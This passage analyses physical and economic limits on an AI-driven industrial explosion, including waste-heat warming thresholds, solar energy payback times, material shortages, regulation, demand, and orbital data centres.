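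Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do make the distinction. Their "Kelvin limit" is the point at which heat from non-solar sources such as fusion brings Earth's surface to 373 K. They calculate that energy demand growing at 15% a year would match the whole solar input after about 61 years and reach the Kelvin limit after 67.

Two assumptions affect the date. The calculation appears to start from 255 K, which leaves out the greenhouse effect. Starting from the real surface temperature shortens 67 years to about 62. More importantly, the calculation applies 15% growth to all energy use, but that is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of world electricity in 2024. If only AI's share grew that fast, reaching 373 K would take a little over a century. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) objects that people could not survive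 anywhere near 373 K, so 67 years is an upper bound. With the same 15% growth in all energy use, the 2 °C limit is only 28 years away.

The most alarming estimate comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), who calculate in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that warming will reach the 1.5 °C threshold in 6.5 years. They estimate that the remaining 0.3 °C of warming takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10²² joules that Earth now gains each year. But greenhouse gases cause most of that gain, as they acknowledge. All human energy use supplies only about 3% of it, and would take more than 200 years to supply the heat needed for 0.3 °C of warming. The 6.5 years is therefore an estimate about climate change, and is almost no help in working out how much energy AI could use. Their earlier paper separates solar from non-solar heat, but gives no numerical limit.

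More efficient computing is a common answer to such warnings. It gets more computation from each joule, though each joule still produces the same heat. Zhu and Zhu reply that efficiency has a limit, and that present logic operations typically use about 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. Reaching that minimum would allow almost 17 more doublings of computing without any more heat. The 50- to 1,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible for ordinary chips would allow six to ten. Either would allow far more computing, but would do little for the mines, smelters and robots of an industrial explosion.

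### Rapid growth and the slow ocean

To make the thresholds comparable, the table starts from 20 TW for each and counts all the added energy as non-solar heat. The warming for each threshold is based on the model named in its row.

| Threshold | Model | Added heat | Multiple of present use | Years at 2% growth | Years if energy use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C of warming | IPCC sensitivity | 1.3 PW | 65 | 210 | 6 |
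| 2 to 5 °C from waste heat | Hein and Rudelle | 3–7.6 PW | 150–380 | 250–300 | 7–9 |
| 6 °C of warming | Balbi and Lingam | 10 PW | 520 | 320 | 9 |
| Runaway greenhouse effect | Abbot and Malani | 12–26 PW | 610–1,300 | 320–360 | 9–10 |
| Boiling point | Naudé | 220 PW | 11,000 | 470 | 13 |
| Boiling point | Murphy | 260 PW | 13,000 | 480 | 14 |
| Boiling point | Nachtrieb and Smith | 440 PW | 22,000 | 510 | 14 |

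The runaway greenhouse row gives the most useful upper limit for nuclear power. Abbot and Malani treat waste heat as equivalent to sunlight, and in the climate models they cite, a 10 to 21% increase in sunlight is enough to start runaway warming. The 18 PW from reactors in the earlier example falls within that range.

These dates are calculated as if the temperature responded at once, but the ocean takes decades to warm. Zhu and Zhu use a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, about that of the top 320 metres of the sea. With that capacity and the IPCC's sensitivity, the planet completes about two-thirds of its warming in 23 years. For energy use growing at 2% a year, the lag delays 2 °C of actual warming by about 19 years.

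If energy use doubled every year, the lag would be only about four years, but in that time energy use would grow 16-fold. The economy would be releasing around 22 PW when warming reached 2 °C, enough to risk a runaway greenhouse effect if it continued. Heat might not penetrate so deep into the ocean in so short a time. If it warmed only the top 70 metres, the lag would be about two years and the release about 6 PW. Either way, an economy that waited for the warming to appear would already be far past the sustainable level. It could still cut back, because waste heat, unlike carbon dioxide, stops accumulating when people stop releasing it. But the ocean would take decades to cool.

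## Whether growth would reach the ceiling before something else stopped it

An energy ceiling only matters if growth gets that far. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a physicist who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is the most detailed work on how quickly growth could reach it. The series calculates how fast factories, machines and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots and AI did all the labour.

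### How fast an automated economy could double

The data come from US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Companion tables record the buildings and machines each industry owns. An industry's output can go into other products, replace worn-out equipment or become new equipment. Faster growth needs more new equipment, so the maximum growth rate is the one at which output just covers all three uses and leaves nothing for people to consume.

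With plants running around the clock and robots costing $30,000 each, output can grow by at most 79% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it in under 11 months. Poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays lengthen the doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consume a large share of output, it rises to 2.2 years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) summarises the result as a doubling roughly every year.

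All this assumes 2017 production methods, which suit human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes instead that there are no offices, that machines are cheaper and less durable, and that industry returns to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

These figures mostly assume today's energy mix, but fossil fuels can't support many doublings. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and the climate to limit how much coal and gas can be burned. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage instead, at projected 2030 costs, the doubling time is about a year and a half.

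### Energy payback as a speed limit

Solar power is slower because of its energy payback time. An economy whose panels have a payback time of T years could not grow faster than 1/T a year, even if it spent all its energy on more panels. The shortest possible doubling time is

T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 T.

Binder estimates that today's solar power has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the factories and supply chains behind it, so solar supply can't double in less than 1.1 years. By the same measure, the machine-tool industry takes a month to reproduce its own capital, and the steel industry takes under three weeks.

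Most of the energy used to make a solar panel goes into making it last 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel's later years are worth very little, so Binder designs one to last a single year. It is a plastic film that weighs about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. The film is a tandem cell, which here means two stacked layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well even when very thin. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, would supply power at night.

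With storage and 1,000 km of power lines, this system would repay the energy in its own materials in about ten days. The factories need energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to repay what it cost. If g is the growth rate per day, the limit satisfies

g × (10.4 + 154 g) = 1,

where 10.4 days is the payback time without the factories and 154 g is what they add. The solution is 5.4% a day, a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for construction delays makes it 16 days, and using factories like today's instead of lighter ones makes it about a month.

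Nobody has built such a system. Manufacturers don't yet make perovskite tandem cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it would need to last a year. The design also assumes an almost unlimited supply of robots to install and replace the system. But the design doesn't depend on any one component being extremely good. Even if the system took three times as long to produce the energy used to build it, energy supply could still double in about a month.

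### Time to the ceiling

The 6 PW of electricity from panels on all land is 300 times present energy use, or 8.2 doublings.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time from 20 TW to 6 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Today's solar power, if only energy limits growth | 1.1 years | 9 years |
| Today's solar power, whole economy | 1.4 years | 12 years |
| The same, with a slow start | 4 years, then 2, then 1.4 | 15 years |
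| Free energy, other industries as they are now | 5½ months | 4 years |
| One-year panels, if only energy limits growth | 16 days | 4 months |

In Binder's model of the transition, growth starts slowly because the present economy makes too few machine tools and too many consumer goods, and because power stations take a lot of capital to build. Electricity supply therefore takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

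The fourth row shows why the last row is so optimistic. When Binder makes energy free in the model, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because machinery and steel then limit growth. Reaching the ceiling within months would require every other essential industry to speed up as much as solar power. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could, but is less sure about robots and chips, which have long, complicated supply chains.

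A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip-making would be a small part of such an economy, so spending more on it could make up for long lead times. Binder also acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. Money may not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly.

### Materials

The fast design uses very little material per watt, but a petawatt would still require a large amount. Binder compares this amount with the world's reserves, which miners could extract profitably today, and resources, which also include known or likely deposits that may become worth mining. The table's figures are interpolated between the four system sizes Binder considers.

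| Element | Demand passes reserves at | Demand passes resources at |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 TW | No estimate |
| Iodine | 70 TW | Not reached |
| Tin | 0.5 PW | No estimate |
| Nickel | 0.5 PW | 1.4 PW |
| Copper | 1.1 PW | 1.7 PW |
| Lead | 1.6 PW | Not reached |
| Iron | 3.2 PW | Not reached |

Binder rounds the first two to about 100 TW and tin to about 1 PW. Copper demand passes known resources at 1.7 PW, when panels would cover little more than a quarter of the land, whereas Binder writes that copper would run short only once they covered most of it. Nickel, which Binder doesn't discuss, runs short even earlier, although its resource figure is a minimum.

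Some of these shortages look easy to avoid. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it costs more to extract, and Binder expects perovskites without caesium to be possible. Aluminium could replace most of the copper, which is in cables and transformer windings. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make, but half the weight carries the same current, so the payback time would hardly change. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium would be about 1.3 times larger. Nickel and tin are harder to replace, and Binder names no substitute for either. Silicon panels would avoid some of the problem, but growth would be slower.

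Panels that last only one year would also be a poor choice once growth stopped. Replacing 6 PW of them every year would take 22 billion tonnes of carbon annually for the plastics and batteries, which would exhaust fossil fuel reserves in 45 years. The economy would have to recycle nearly everything or switch to durable panels.

Ordinary mining seems a smaller problem. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this and similar increases for other ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

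### Work that machines can't do

Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that machines can do every job the industrial economy needs. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that production depends on "weak links", tasks that are hard to automate and limit total output however productive everything else becomes. In their baseline projection, growth eventually explodes, but AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060.

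Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. Binder expects that AI would probably have automated those tasks too by then.

The arithmetic is right if people can and will switch jobs that easily. But 20-fold growth brings energy use to only 400 TW. Reaching 6 PW would take 300-fold growth, which the existing workforce could support only if people did no more than one task in 300. The objection is therefore much stronger against reaching the ceiling than against the first few doublings.

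### Slow institutions and refusals

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, considers nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. Regulation matters especially here because the four-to-eight-month estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out all regulatory delay.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Power lines, mines and factories face similar waits for permits and land.

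For Binder, slow adoption postpones an industrial explosion without preventing it, and a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a good answer if the delay happens once. A delay to every new factory is different, because it lowers the growth rate itself. In a simple model from the series, an economy that could otherwise grow at a rate r, but waits L years for each new investment to start producing, grows at the rate g that satisfies

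g = r × e^(−gL).

With r at 0.79 and a ten-year wait, the economy doubles every 4.3 years and reaches 6 PW after about 36 years. That is much slower than Binder's estimates but far faster than any economy in history. Ordinary delays probably wouldn't stop growth short of the ceiling, and governments would have to refuse permission altogether to do so.

Binder thinks they could not keep refusing for long. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would go to another. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. Shulman expects a race for the open ocean for similar reasons.

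Competition explains how an industrial explosion could start despite widespread opposition. It is a weaker reason to expect panels on all land, because a permissive country can cover only its own territory. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, which would yield 0.37 PW. That is 18 times the world's current energy use, but only a sixteenth of the land-based ceiling. To generate more, a country would need other countries' land, the sea or space.

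### Who would want so much

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that production has to end in something people want. If owners spent all their income on more machines, output would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities". Rich people can't use unlimited goods, because they have only 24 hours in a day. According to the essay, AI will probably speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but growth probably could not stay at 30% a year, and present institutions probably could not survive even a fraction of that pace.

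It also objects that models of explosive growth often assume that doubling the machines and AI workers at least doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually slows unless new ideas make up the difference, and new ideas are getting harder to find. This objection weakens Binder's estimate less, since that estimate assumes no new ideas. A second identical factory should produce as much as the first as long as it can get materials, energy and robots.

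Too little demand is the harder obstacle to reaching the ceiling. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach around 200 TW, a thirtieth of the 6 PW ceiling. New products would add to this, but houses, cars and appliances alone are unlikely to use the rest.

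Computing or military rivalry might keep demand growing. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day, another answered that there is no limit to what an arms race can cost. The first reader objected that this was a very specific scenario, not a normal extension of today's economy. That objection seems right, because Binder's analysis shows what an economy could do if its owners wanted it to grow as fast as possible, and the case that they would want this depends mainly on competition. Vasco Grilo made a similar criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). He wrote that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

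### Whether industry would leave Earth first

Shulman puts the energy available in the wider solar system at about two billion times what reaches Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, so using all of it would allow 31 more doublings.

Industry might start moving into space long before it ran out of room on Earth. A panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives about seven times as much energy as the same area of average land, and it needs no battery for the night. Computing is the obvious first candidate because the information it produces is easy to send back to the ground. Moving it off Earth would also leave more land and sea for nature and reduce the waste heat released at the surface.

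SpaceX already plans to do this. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission licensed its Starmind project, a network of up to a million data-centre satellites. They would be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The company must have the first in orbit by November 2033 and the whole network by November 2040 (Neenan 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

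Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips in orbit. SpaceX itself says that its goal would take thousands of launches a year. US authorities have approved or cleared about 145 a year for Starship, the rocket it would use, which has reached orbit twice. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the commission over the licence.)

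Cooling satellites looks physically possible, and the harder problem seems to be the weight of the radiators. Like Earth, a satellite can lose heat only as radiation. A flat radiator at 57 °C sheds about 1.3 kilowatts per square metre from both sides combined, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. At that rate, a satellite would need about a quarter as much radiator area as solar panel area.

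Even the full network would generate little power compared with what an industrial explosion would use. If every satellite were a 75-metre square covered with 30%-efficient panels, a million of them would generate 2.3 TW, about a ninth of present energy use. Canales examines what it would take to launch 100 gigawatts of capacity a year. An economy on the ground that doubled present energy use in a year would add 200 times that much.

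Suppose Binder's plastic film worked in space at 25% efficiency. Matching the land-based ceiling of 6 PW would then take 1.8 billion tonnes of film, or 18 million launches at 100 tonnes each, before adding any chips or radiators. The obstacle is a shortage of rockets and launch sites rather than energy. The panels would generate the theoretical minimum energy needed to lift themselves in about three hours. Real rockets use more than ten times that minimum, which the panels would generate in a day or two. An industrial explosion could also build the rockets and launch sites, if it had time before it ran out of land for panels.

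Low orbits would not provide much more room for growth, however. The sunlight that passes within 1,000 km of Earth's surface without hitting the planet equals only 34% of the sunlight that hits Earth, and panels that collected more than that would have to shade the ground. But a disc reaching out to geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, would receive 44 times as much sunlight as Earth does.
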